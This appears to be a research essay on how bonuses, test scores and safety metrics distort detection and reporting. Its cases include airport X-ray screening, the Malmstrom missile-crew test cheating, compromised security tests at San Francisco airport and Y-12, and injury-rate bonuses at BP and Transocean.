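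Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually miss a larger share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that people want more evidence before reporting a target and give up the search sooner, not necessarily that they have become worse at recognising threats.

The 2005 miss rates show how much a stricter criterion could explain. If people used the best criterion for overall accuracy when half the images contained a tool, a miss rate of 7% implies a d′ of about 2.95. The table shows how they would perform with the same sensitivity on 1,000 images, ten of which contained a tool.

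| Criterion, as a likelihood ratio | Tools found, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 99, the best for overall accuracy | 4.7 | 1 |
| 17, which gives the observed 30% miss rate | 7.0 | 8 |
| 1, which would restore the 7% miss rate | 9.3 | 69 |

Missing 30% of the tools isn't necessarily careless, because people who cared only about overall accuracy would miss more than half. To bring misses back down to 7%, people would have to give hits and misses 99 times as much weight as the other outcomes, and false alarms would rise about ninefold.

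### Paying people to find rare targets

In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) asked people to detect a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied both how often it appeared and what people gained or lost by detecting or missing it. People detected the object less often as it became rarer. But they maximised their expected reward, after adjusting for the fact that they did not value rewards in direct proportion to their size. People who maximise reward in this way will report more rare targets if the reward for finding them is large enough, but they may do so only by accepting weaker evidence, without getting better at telling whether a target is present.

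In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards varied by target than when every target earned the same. When rarer targets earned more, frequency had a stronger effect than reward. A flat bonus for every catch might therefore do little for the rarest threats, and an employer would have to set a separate bonus for them. Even then, people might find the better-paid targets by searching for them first, at the expense of the others.

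A bonus could help more if people miss targets because they stop searching too soon. Searching the rest of the bag can reveal a threat the screener would have missed, so hits could rise without a matching rise in false alarms. However, slowing people's responses did not help in later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, which *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises. The researchers tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and mixing common targets with the rare ones. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection of rare targets, and these bursts also raised false alarms.

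People who often see planted guns may get better at finding guns without getting better at finding an unfamiliar bomb. Planting also takes staff time that could be used in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases into a set of mammograms did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram.

### How airports plant fictitious weapons

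Airports use a system called threat image projection, or TIP, which inserts a stored image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item into the X-ray images of real bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was projected. If it was, the system removes the image and the screener examines the bag again. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. Screeners are usually scored on their hit rate, the share of projected items they detect.

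Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of screeners' scores from a European airport. Software inserted fictional threats into the X-ray images of 2.9% of cabin bags. The 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million of these images, which implies that they screened about 41 million bags in total.

TIP scores reflect an ability to find real weapons. The airport ran covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of the items in the 1,184 tests that Buser and colleagues analysed. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 46% better odds of finding the item, which means a detection rate of about 85% compared with 79%.

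But that relationship does not show that paying for higher TIP scores would improve real detection. Hit rates were higher on TIP images than in covert tests. Screeners at an international airport judged that about a third of TIP images looked unrealistic or had visible flaws, and a bonus would give screeners a reason to learn to spot those flaws.

Hit rates at the European airport rose during the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned the images. Each of the two image libraries held about 1,000 images, showing about 250 objects from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. At the average rate of 345 projections per half-year, a screener would see each object about 1.4 times a year, which gave some chance to learn the library but little practice with any one image.

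The hit rate also leaves out false alarms. The airport counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of the rejected bags contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray, so Buser and colleagues could not separate sensitivity from the criterion. A screener who stopped every bag to raise their score would be noticed as the bags piled up, but one who stopped a few more each hour might just seem diligent.

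Some systems, mainly for checked baggage, can avoid this problem by showing stored images of whole bags, including harmless ones. The airport knows what is in each stored bag, so it can count false alarms as well as hits.

Planted items can also change how screeners react to real threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a bag contains no planted item may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Paying screeners only for finding planted items would strengthen that habit, because they could earn no bonus from the bag once the system showed that the suspicious object was not a test.

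### How many tests a fair bonus would need

An employer who ties pay to individual scores needs to know how much of the difference between employees' scores is luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Buser and colleagues cite recommendations that reliability be at least 0.7 for a first indication, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, when the score has consequences for the individual. The table shows how many projections a screener needed to reach these levels in the first and last half-years of the data.

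| Reliability | Projections needed, first half-year | Screeners who saw fewer | Projections needed, last half-year | Screeners who saw fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

The requirement doubled mainly because hit rates approached the maximum, which left smaller differences between screeners to measure. Harder images would restore those differences, but at an airport that ties pay to scores, they would also lower screeners' expected pay.

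If an airport pays a bonus to anyone who detects at least 85 of 100 projected items, a screener who detects 80% in the long run has about a 13% chance of earning it, and one who detects 85% has only slightly more than an even chance. Covert tests are more realistic but much too rare to base individual bonuses on. The screeners in the analysis averaged about 2.5 covert tests each in four years.

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 took an average of 214 projections. It would be very hard to test an operator at a weapons console that many times. If a unit planted errors in 2% of recommendations, an operator would have to review 10,700 recommendations to see 214 errors. A screener may inspect 10,700 bags in half a year, but an operator at a quiet console could take far longer to review that many recommendations.

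Airports can help screeners keep detecting threats without tying pay to test scores, by limiting how long they work at one position. The research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which screeners' TIP hit rates fell after ten minutes when their workload was high, by 2% at first and then at an increasing rate. Screeners at the European airport usually changed position about every 20 minutes, which limits this decline but may not prevent it.

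### Airports that reward or penalise scores

Low TIP scores already have consequences for screeners. The European Union requires more training for those who score below a set threshold, and they often have to pass a recertification before returning to screening. Buser and colleagues add that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, but do not say whether the rewards are financial.

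*Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017) is an ethnography of an Italian international airport. Between 2013 and 2015, Bassetti observed staff and interviewed them about the conflicting pressures on their work. A change to the TIP system had unplanned effects, and Bassetti argues that such effects can increase workers' resistance. A bonus might therefore meet resistance even if its formula is sound. No published study appears to compare detection before and after an airport began paying for TIP scores.

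### Performance pay at the TSA

The TSA has tried performance pay on a much larger scale, though it tied the money to ratings rather than to each threat found. Route Fifty's *TSA performance bonuses are pass-fail* (2003) describes an interim system that the new agency borrowed from the Federal Aviation Administration. The system set expectations for each employee at the start of the appraisal cycle and used a pass-fail result to decide who received a bonus.

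In 2006, the TSA introduced the Performance Accountability and Standards System (PASS). Under the TSA's 2010 directive, officers received one of four final ratings, which determined the size of their end-of-year salary increase, lump sum or both. An officer had to work under an approved performance plan for at least 90 days before receiving a rating.

Raises and lump sums create different incentives. A $500 raise is worth $5,000 to an officer who stays for ten years, and it continues even if the officer becomes less careful. A $500 lump sum is a smaller reward, but the officer has to earn it again the next year. Both arrive long after most of the work they reward, unlike the payments in the photograph experiment, which depended on each answer.

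An annual rating can cover duties that a count of prohibited items caught leaves out, but an officer who has let a knife through unnoticed may hesitate to report it to the person about to rate them.

TIP produced individual scores during the same period. The TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, a public description from 2009, says that the tests let the agency evaluate individual performance and shape its training. This does not show that TIP scores counted towards PASS ratings or pay.

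Even the TSA would have had difficulty judging whether PASS improved detection. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the TSA's test records in *Aviation Security* (2016). It found that some airports had not reported required data on officers' ability to identify prohibited items between fiscal years 2009 and 2014, a period that includes the 2010 directive. It also found that TSA officials did not systematically look for national trends in test results. The TSA itself had concluded that the pass rates from one covert-testing programme, which used role players at airports, were unreliable.

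The public version of GAO's 2019 review of covert testing omits the test results because the TSA considered them classified or sensitive. This secrecy may be necessary to keep attackers from learning the weak points, but it also stops independent researchers from checking whether a pay scheme works.

### Tip-offs at San Francisco airport

Covert tests work only if screeners do not know who is carrying the weapon. Staff at San Francisco International Airport told screeners who it was, according to the Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006). The office ran some of the tests, and the TSA's internal investigators ran others.

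San Francisco was one of five airports in a pilot programme that used private screeners under TSA supervision. The contractor, Covenant Aviation Security, ran a control room with extensive camera coverage. Between August 2003 and May 2004, its staff followed testers through the airport on camera and on foot, and sent the testers' descriptions and locations to the checkpoints. The inspectors concluded that these messages helped checkpoint supervisors identify testers and pass the tests.

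Two embarrassing events led to the practice. On 6 February 2003, a security breach forced the airport to evacuate its largest terminal, disrupting more than 40 flights at an estimated cost of $800,000. Twenty days later, journalists tested the checkpoints without authorisation. The TSA's deputy director at the airport then arranged for the control room to alert checkpoint supervisors whenever covert testing began. Managers said they wanted the control room to be able to react quickly to a breach.

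That reason could explain why staff tracked the testers, but not why they sent descriptions of them to the screeners being tested. TSA managers denied ordering the descriptions and said the contractor had sent any such messages on its own initiative. Covenant's officials and staff gave the inspectors evidence that the verbal instructions came from a member of TSA management.

The descriptions stopped in May 2004, after a control-room employee refused to provide them and urged Covenant's managers to intervene. Until January 2005, supervisors continued to hear when a test had begun. In November 2004, a screener wrote to both organisations, accusing them of compromising tests and covering up security breaches. The inspectors confirmed the first allegation but found no evidence of an intentional cover-up. The screener sued for wrongful dismissal in February 2005.

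The evidence supports the conclusion that the covert tests were gamed, but not that pay was the reason. The private company had an obvious interest in good results, and the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the TSA Passenger and Baggage Screening Pilot Program* (2004) lists a "Fee Determining Official" and a "Performance Evaluation Plan" among its abbreviations, which suggests that the TSA adjusted contractors' fees for performance. But the 2006 findings do not link the tip-offs to a fee, and a performance-based fee would not necessarily have depended on covert tests.

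Defense Daily reports that TSA officials also compromised the inspector general's 2006 tests of access controls at several airports. They used a central communications network to tell field staff the test methods and even describe a tester. Managers may spread such information simply to protect their reputation or because they are concerned about an unexplained intruder.

Whatever the motive for a tip-off, passing a test because of one can conceal a checkpoint's need for training, more staff or better equipment. A bonus based on covert tests would give screeners and their managers another reason to pass on a warning. At a weapons unit, the people who know which recommendations are planted should therefore not work for a commander whose evaluation depends on the score.

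The San Francisco review also shows how hard it can be to count failures reliably. The TSA had 28 categories of security incident, some with overlapping definitions. If a passenger set off an alarm and the screener failed to resolve it, an airport could record either a breach of the checkpoint or improper screening. TSA managers said that reporting varied widely between airports as a result. If a bonus depended on having few breaches, the choice of category in such cases would affect pay.

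### Screening and pay up to 2026

John Roth, the DHS inspector general, told senators about later covert tests in which auditors with no special training found consistently disappointing results at eight airports, including some with private screeners. The causes included failures of technology and procedures as well as human error, so a bonus for screeners could address only part of the problem.

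Managers also have to act on the results. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that another round of covert tests had found serious vulnerabilities at airports across the country. Five months after the inspector general's warning, the TSA had not responded. Paying screeners to find more weapons would not have required the agency to fix the weaknesses its auditors had already found.

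By then, TSA officers had gone 40 days without pay because Congress had not approved the department's funding. In such circumstances, an employer might offer an attendance bonus, which pays people for coming to work, not for what they detect. The bonus could help detection indirectly by keeping enough officers at the checkpoint for regular breaks and rotation. But it could also bring in officers who are too tired to search well, and the employer could not tell from a rise in attendance which had happened.

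## Test scores, promotion and cheating among US nuclear missile crews

Airports score their screeners on planted threats and usually retrain those who do badly. The US Air Force gave its nuclear missile launch officers written tests every month, and the scores came to decide who was promoted. In 2014, investigators found that dozens of officers at one base had shared the answers or known that others did. Officers received no cash bonus for high scores, although those who were promoted would eventually earn more.

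### Watching missiles that nobody expects to launch

The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* reports that every day 90 officers, mostly in their twenties, rode lifts 40 to 60 feet underground for a 24-hour watch over Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles. They worked through checklists that hardly ever changed, and the rest of the time they could read, study, watch television or sleep. Most spent about four years on these crews.

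The job resembles supervising an autonomous weapon in its long, uneventful watches and in the damage a mistake could do. But a missile officer keeps the system in working order and would launch the missiles on the President's orders, rather than checking a machine's judgement about a target. Commanders therefore had no machine errors or launches by which to judge officers.

They relied on tests instead. Each month, crew members took three written tests of about 30 questions each and completed a session in a launch simulator, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Wilson led Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force. The tests covered launch codes, missile operations and the orders for nuclear war, and the pass mark was 90%.

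### Why 90% was not enough

When a watch went well, nothing happened, so supervisors had little except mistakes to compare officers by. Fujii-Takamoto (2016), in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force*, explains that anyone who scored below 100% on a test attracted unwelcome attention and effectively lost the chance at posts that led to promotion. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that in some cases the scores alone had determined who got promoted. Commanders also wanted high averages to show that their units were ready for inspections, because a failed inspection could end their careers.

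Officers competed mostly for posts away from the missiles. A successful crew member became an instructor and then moved to an office job in the squadron, group or wing, so doing well on tests of missile duty helped officers spend less time on it.

A perfect score is also a poor way to compare people who all know the material well. The table shows how officers would do on 30-question tests if they had the same chance of knowing each answer.

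| Share of answers the officer knows | Chance of passing one test | Chance of a perfect score on one test | Chance of three perfect scores in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 51% | 2% | almost none |
| 97% | 99% | 40% | 6% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 74% | 40% |

An officer who knew 99.9% of the answers would still have only about a one in three chance of making no mistakes in a year of 36 tests. Study packets and practice tests may have made the real questions easier than this assumes. Still, where commanders expect 100% every month, good officers will sometimes fall short through bad luck unless they have the answers in advance.

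### Answers by text message

The Air Force discovered the cheating during an investigation into illegal drugs, when agents from its Office of Special Investigations found test material on the phones of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, one of three missile bases. The first official announcement, *34 ICBM Launch Officers Implicated in Cheating Probe* (2014), came in mid-January. By late March, 100 officers were under investigation at a base with roughly 200 missile officers.

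A team led by Lieutenant General James Holmes reviewed 88 of the cases and upheld the allegations in 79. These cases involved officers who had sent, received or asked for answers, and others who had known about the cheating and said nothing. Investigators called the four officers at the centre of the exchange "the librarians", according to PBS's *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (2014). The messages went back to November 2011, and one contained a photograph of a classified answer.

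Lowther (2015), who served on Holmes's team, writes in *A year later* that none of the officers who cheated did so in order to pass, and that they wanted perfect scores to improve their prospects and avoid punishment. Wilson also said that none of them had needed the answers to pass. This is plausible, since an officer who knows 97% of the material is unlikely to fail a test with a 90% pass mark. But it cannot be confirmed from the scores, because they don't show how much an officer knew without the answers.

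The Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom, including four squadron commanders, for failing to supervise their crews, although none had taken part in the cheating. The wing commander resigned. A year later, Lowther reported that 16 of the officers involved in misconduct had received formal punishment without a trial, including a reprimand and loss of pay. Most of the others had received milder administrative penalties, and four cases were still open.

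### What the commanders could not see

Wilson said that a strong fear of failure had kept airmen from identifying and correcting their weaknesses. Holmes's investigators found that crews thought it counterproductive to point out their own errors. A mistake in training could take an officer off duty, and many believed that any error might end a career. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that James called this a "climate of fear".

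Suppose half a squadron is unsure how to handle a rare fault in the launch equipment. If officers answer the test question honestly, many get it wrong and the instructors know what to teach next month. But if they share the answer to protect their scores, the commander sees perfect results and the instructors move on without covering the fault. A company that pays a bonus for few recorded injuries runs a similar risk, because workers may not report their injuries.

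The cheating also went unreported for about two years. James said things could have been very different if one person had spoken up. But according to the Center for Public Integrity, 60% of those asked at Malmstrom said their squadron leaders already knew. An officer who believes that has little reason to report it. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports the official finding that no commander knew of this particular cheating, although leaders had pressed for high scores while tacitly condoning rule-bending. Both accounts could be right if leaders knew that crews helped one another on tests but not that they were texting the answers.

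Investigators found no cheating at the other two missile bases, but they did not look as hard there. Wilson said the Air Force had asked every crew member about compromised tests and followed the evidence it had, none of which pointed beyond Malmstrom. Few crew members would volunteer such information if they expected one wrong test answer to damage their careers. Fujii-Takamoto notes that surveys and focus groups found similar attitudes to testing at the other bases.

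It is less clear that the perfect scores hid a dangerous lack of skill. Malmstrom failed a nuclear security and safety inspection in August 2013, but *U.S. ICBM Force* (MacDonald, 2014) describes a failed exercise that summer in which a security team, not a launch crew, had to respond to the simulated capture of a missile silo. In 2013, the Air Force also took 17 crew officers at the base in Minot, North Dakota, off watch for two months after poor inspection results, including marginal performances in the launch simulator. This suggests that simulators can expose weaknesses, but not that written tests had concealed them.

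### Boredom, neglect and a few bad officers

Fujii-Takamoto thinks the investigation put too much blame on the missile force's senior leaders and too little on the Air Force's neglect of the force over nearly 25 years. After the Cold War, the Air Force cut the number of missiles, moved the force from one command to another and let its equipment age. Lowther describes crews driving for up to three hours in worn-out vehicles to reach launch centres that badly needed cleaning and repair. Staff cuts also left few mid-level officers to guide the lieutenants and captains, who became more loyal to one another than to their commanders.

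There is good evidence that morale was low before the scandal. In a 2008 survey, only 37% of the Air Force's nuclear personnel wanted to stay in nuclear work until they retired, compared with 62% in the Navy and 83% in the Army. The Center for Public Integrity also cites a RAND study that found missile officers were court-martialled at more than twice the overall Air Force rate in 2011 and 2012.

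Officers who could already pass risked cheating for a few more points because commanders used those points to decide careers. Neglect and boredom do not explain this, since someone who had merely stopped caring about the job would have settled for 93%. They do explain some things that test scores cannot, such as drug use or crews leaving blast doors open while they slept.

Boredom probably strengthened the incentive to get perfect test scores, because uneventful watches gave supervisors little else to judge people by and made office jobs look attractive. Poor leadership is also hard to separate from that incentive, since leaders treated 100% as the standard and, in some cases, ignored crews helping each other reach it.

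Wilson offered a narrower explanation, saying that the cheating would probably never have happened without the four officers at its centre, three of whom were also under investigation for drugs. Their role might explain why investigators found a network at Malmstrom but not at the other two bases, where the pressures were similar. But it does not explain why so many others wanted the answers the four supplied.

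The Air Force had urgent reasons not to wait, and it changed almost everything at all three bases. It could have learned more by changing the grading at only one of them.

### Pass-fail grading and flat pay

The first change was to record only whether an officer had passed, with the pass mark still at 90%. For the officer in the table who knows 97% of the material, seeing the answers in advance raises the chance of a perfect score from 40% to 100%, but the chance of passing by only about one percentage point. Pass-fail grading therefore removes most of a competent officer's reason to cheat. But an officer who knows 88%, whose weakness the commander most needs to find, still has a lot to gain from cheating.

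The Air Force soon replaced the monthly tests with an extra simulator session, in which crews could make mistakes without losing their qualification. It also planned to publish a bank of up to 500 things that crews must know, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Crews have less to gain from leaking questions that everyone may study. For formal evaluations, Wilson proposed copying the system for aircrews, who every 17 months take written tests, handle an emergency in a simulator and then do their normal job under observation.

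In March 2014, a team was considering incentives suggested by missile personnel, ranging from a badge for skilled technicians to extra pay. A flat payment for missile duty would give officers no reason to protect a perfect score, and it would encourage them to stay in missile work, whereas the old system had rewarded people for leaving. But if officers lost the payment when they lost their qualification, those close to failing would have one more reason to hide a mistake.

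One of several reviews that followed found morale problems throughout the nuclear forces and blamed micromanagement, excessive inspection and general neglect, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Independent Review of DOD's Nuclear Enterprise*. Lowther returned to the three bases after a year and interviewed more than 50 people. He found a stark contrast with his first visit, and wrote that 98% of the recommendations from the Air Force's improvement programme were in place or under way. Crews were getting new vehicles, cleaner launch centres and more staff, though some experienced officers feared that a new commander would move the money elsewhere.

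Lowther had helped investigate the scandal and was sympathetic to the missile force, and he relied on interviews rather than a count of the errors that crews reported. His account is fair evidence that working conditions had improved, but much weaker evidence that officers had become more willing to admit mistakes. Because so much changed at once, it also can't show how much the new grading contributed.

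### Guards who had seen the attack plans

On 26 June 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which stores enriched uranium, defended it against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two. They won all four, and the site manager became suspicious.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirms that two of the guards in the test had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that seeing them had affected what they did or told others, but the inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

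The exercise was meant to collect realistic data for the site's security plan. The simulations had pointed to two possible weaknesses, and the guards' victories made both look like false alarms. Because the exercise was compromised, it could not show whether the simulations were right. This is clearer evidence than anything from Malmstrom that protecting a result can hide a possible weakness in the defence itself.

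Current and former guards told the inspectors that such practices went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building and wall the attackers would target, replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones, and kept extra armed guards on standby. Some guards had allegedly put batteries in backwards or smeared Vaseline on the sensors that registered simulated gunshots, so they could not be "killed". The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. Two employees whom witnesses accused of involvement denied passing on secret information.

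The guards worked for a private contractor, Wackenhut Services, which earned part of its income from an award fee that the department set under a performance evaluation plan. The contract required Wackenhut to provide the necessary level of protection, and the company had to comply with all the department's regulations to receive the full fee. The fee therefore depended on Wackenhut's general performance, but the inspectors did not say that the result of this exercise determined any part of it. They recommended that the department consider their findings when it next set the fee. As with the tip-offs before covert tests at San Francisco airport, money is a possible motive, but so is the wish to avoid an embarrassing defeat.

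Wackenhut's employees had also helped plan the exercises in which its guards took part, and the inspectors recommended stronger barriers between the two roles. Those barriers failed again in 2012. After a security breach at Y-12 that July, the department began an inspection that included tests of the guards' knowledge and skills, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports that the government emailed a test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used it as a "training aid". They told investigators they had not noticed the heading, "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key".

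## Safety bonuses and the reporting of accidents and near misses

The missile officers at Malmstrom cheated to keep their test records perfect. Many companies reward a clean safety record, which can give workers a similar reason not to report accidents. An injury-rate bonus pays workers or managers when the company records few injuries. A reporting bonus pays people for reporting hazards or near misses, events that could have hurt someone but did not, such as an interceptor narrowly missing a friendly aircraft.

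### How a clean record can hide injuries

The number of injuries a company records depends on two things:

recorded injuries = actual injuries × share that workers report.

Suppose workers at a factory suffer 40 injuries a year and report 90% of them, so the factory records 36. The company then introduces a bonus for low injury rates, and workers still suffer 40 injuries but report only 60% of them. Recorded injuries fall by a third, to 24. They would fall just as far if actual injuries dropped to about 27 and workers kept reporting 90% of them, so managers cannot tell from the record whether injuries or reporting fell.

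GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) gives the example of a $100 bonus for a year without a reported injury. If each worker earns the bonus separately, a worker who reports a cut hand loses $100. If each member of a crew of 20 earns it only when nobody on the crew reports an injury, the other 19 workers also lose $100 each, which gives them a reason to press the injured worker to say nothing.

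The crew may also have little chance of earning the prize honestly. If each worker has a 5% chance of being injured during the year, a crew of 20 has only a 36% chance of finishing the year without an injury. The pressure not to report falls mainly on the first person hurt, because once the crew has lost that year's prize, later reports can't affect it.

Experts told GAO that workers are most likely to hide an injury when it is minor or easy to conceal and the reward is large. Deaths and amputations are hard to hide. If reported minor injuries fall sharply after a bonus begins but serious ones do not, managers should therefore suspect that workers are leaving minor injuries unreported.

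### What the research found

GAO reviewed 26 peer-reviewed studies of workplace safety from 2001 to 2011. Six evaluated incentive programmes, and only two of those examined whether the programmes affected reporting. One surveyed nurses about how often people in their workplaces reported injuries, and found that injury-rate bonuses had no effect. The other found that rewards for safe behaviour had no effect on reported or unreported injuries and near misses. Both relied on workers' beliefs about reporting, which may differ from how people reported.

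Three of the other four studies found that some programmes reduced injury rates. Two of the three examined programmes that combined injury-rate bonuses with rewards for safe behaviour, so they could not separate the effects of the two incentives. The third found a reduction only with rewards for safe behaviour. All three acknowledged that workers might have reported a smaller share of their injuries, and GAO judged none of the six studies sound enough to generalise from.

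The case against injury-rate bonuses therefore rests largely on the reasoning that they create an incentive to hide injuries, and on the opinions of some of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed. Better evidence is lacking partly because researchers would need workers' medical records to find hidden injuries, and they usually cannot get them.

There is more evidence on safety culture. Of 21 studies, 16 found that a good safety culture improved workers' behaviour, injury rates or reporting. Three of the four that looked specifically at reporting found that workers reported more where the culture was good. Companies with a good safety culture may also differ in other ways, such as having better equipment, but these results suggest that a bonus matters less than how managers treat the people who report.

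In GAO's 2010 survey, an estimated 22% of US manufacturers had bonuses for low injury rates, and 69% had systems for disciplining workers who broke safety rules. Pressure can also come from customers. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% had injury-rate bonuses if clients had asked for their injury rates, compared with 13% if clients had not. An arms company or military unit that had to show a low error rate to keep its contract or funding might pass that pressure on to its operators in the same way.

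### Changing rules in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses employers' injury records to decide which sites to inspect. A bonus that suppresses reports can therefore keep inspectors away from a dangerous site. In 2011, OSHA banned bonuses based on injury rates at sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections.

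In May 2016, OSHA published a rule against retaliating against workers who report injuries. Its preamble suggested that incentive programmes were generally suspect because they could discourage reports or create peer pressure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018). OSHA Law Blog's *OSHA Clarifies Agency's Position on Drug Testing and Safety Incentive Policies* (2018) adds that OSHA originally considered some of these programmes violations of the rule.

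OSHA softened its position in October 2018 without changing the rule. In a memorandum to its regional offices, OSHA (2018) allowed employers to withhold a bonus because of a reported injury if they took adequate precautions to ensure that employees felt free to report. It warned that a promise not to retaliate may not be enough when reporting would mean losing a substantial reward. It suggested adding rewards for identifying unsafe conditions, training on the right to report, and a way to measure how willing employees are to report.

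Measuring workers' willingness to report would help most, because it could show whether a low injury count reflects few injuries or unreported ones. Rewards for identifying hazards do less to offset the pressure on an injured worker, who can collect the reward for pointing out a loose railing and still hide a sprained wrist to protect the crew's prize. The memorandum explains when OSHA would penalise an employer, but it gives no evidence that the suggested precautions keep workers reporting honestly.

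### Few injuries at a dangerous refinery

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates, according to GAO. At the urging of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP formed and funded an inquiry (CSB, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*). This inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), is better known as the Baker Panel, after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker.

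The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety, which concerns leaks and other failures of the plant itself. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* gives slips, falls and vehicle accidents as examples of personal safety problems. BP had greatly reduced personal injuries and mistook this for a sign that its processes were acceptably safe, according to the panel's statement in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. The inquiry found dangerously thin pipes, overdue equipment tests and a failure to learn from near misses at all five of BP's US refineries.

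Injury rates are a poor measure of such dangers. Suppose a refinery has ten minor injuries a year, and neglected pipes raise its annual chance of an explosion from one in 1,000 to one in 100. It would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without an explosion, and it might record ten injuries a year throughout. A bonus for reducing injuries would encourage managers to fix floors that cause falls before pipes that could cause an explosion.

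It is unclear how much the bonuses at Texas City contributed to the neglect. The panel also found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions, so they might have stayed quiet even without the bonuses.

### Transocean's safety bonus for 2010

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded over BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. Transocean later told shareholders that its injury statistics made 2010 "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The US Securities and Exchange Commission asked the company to explain the claim, and it replied in August 2011 (Transocean, 2011).

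In a further letter that November, Transocean (2011) set out how it had calculated executives' bonuses. Safety made up a quarter of the target bonus, split equally between two rates:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

potential severity rate = total severity points × 200,000 / hours worked.

About 100 full-time employees work 200,000 hours in a year. A recordable injury is one that needs more than minor first aid, and a death counts as one injury. Severity points reflect the harm an incident could have caused, from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The managers responsible for the rig scored each incident, subject to company review.

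Meeting the target for either rate earned 100% of that part of the bonus, and beating it by 20% earned 200%. The table shows the results for all five measures.

| Measure | Share of target bonus | Target | Result in 2010 | Payout under the formula | Contribution to final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 12.5% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0%, after the board's adjustment |
| Potential severity rate | 12.5% | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% | 16.8% |
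| Cash flow, after a charge for capital | 50% | $1.05 billion | $226 million | 0% | 0% |
| Net cost of new rigs | 10% | $685 million | $792.6 million | 0% | 0% |
| New business software | 15% | Several | Best or near-best scores | 187% | 28.0% |
| Total | 100% | | | | 44.8% |

Transocean gives the software payout as 173%, but its own scales produce 187%, which is also the figure needed to reach the 44.8% total.

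The chief executive, Steven Newman, received $374,062, according to Ghana Business News' *Rig owner in Gulf oil spill gives executives big bonuses* (2011). About $140,000 of that came from the potential severity rate. After public criticism, the executives said they would donate their safety bonuses (Oil & Gas Journal, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*).

Nine of the 11 people killed were Transocean employees, and their deaths counted under the company's definitions, although *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) said its statistics ignored the 11 deaths. The nine deaths had little effect because the rate covered the whole fleet. If each added 30 points, they made up 270 of the year's 7,133 points, or less than 4%. Without them, the severity payout would have been about 152% instead of 134.8%, a difference of roughly $18,000 for Newman. The fleet could have had 17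 more deaths and still met its severity target. Reducing that part of the bonus to zero would have taken about 70 more deaths than actually occurred.

The directors on the pay committee could override the formula. On Newman's recommendation, they cut the payout for the injury rate to zero because of the deaths, but kept the payout for severity. They had been stricter in earlier years, paying nothing for safety after two deaths in 2008 and giving the top executives no bonus at all after four in 2009. From 2008 to 2010, the injury rate fell from 0.86 to 0.77 and then 0.74, while deaths rose from two to four to nine. These figures show how far the two measures can diverge, but they are not evidence of a steady trend, because one explosion caused all nine deaths in 2010.

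Potential severity was the better of the two safety measures, because a near miss could raise it even if nobody was hurt. However, the highest score was 30 points, so a loss of control that could kill a whole crew could score no higher than a falling tool that could kill one person. The formula also did not measure spilled oil or how well crews kept their wells under control.

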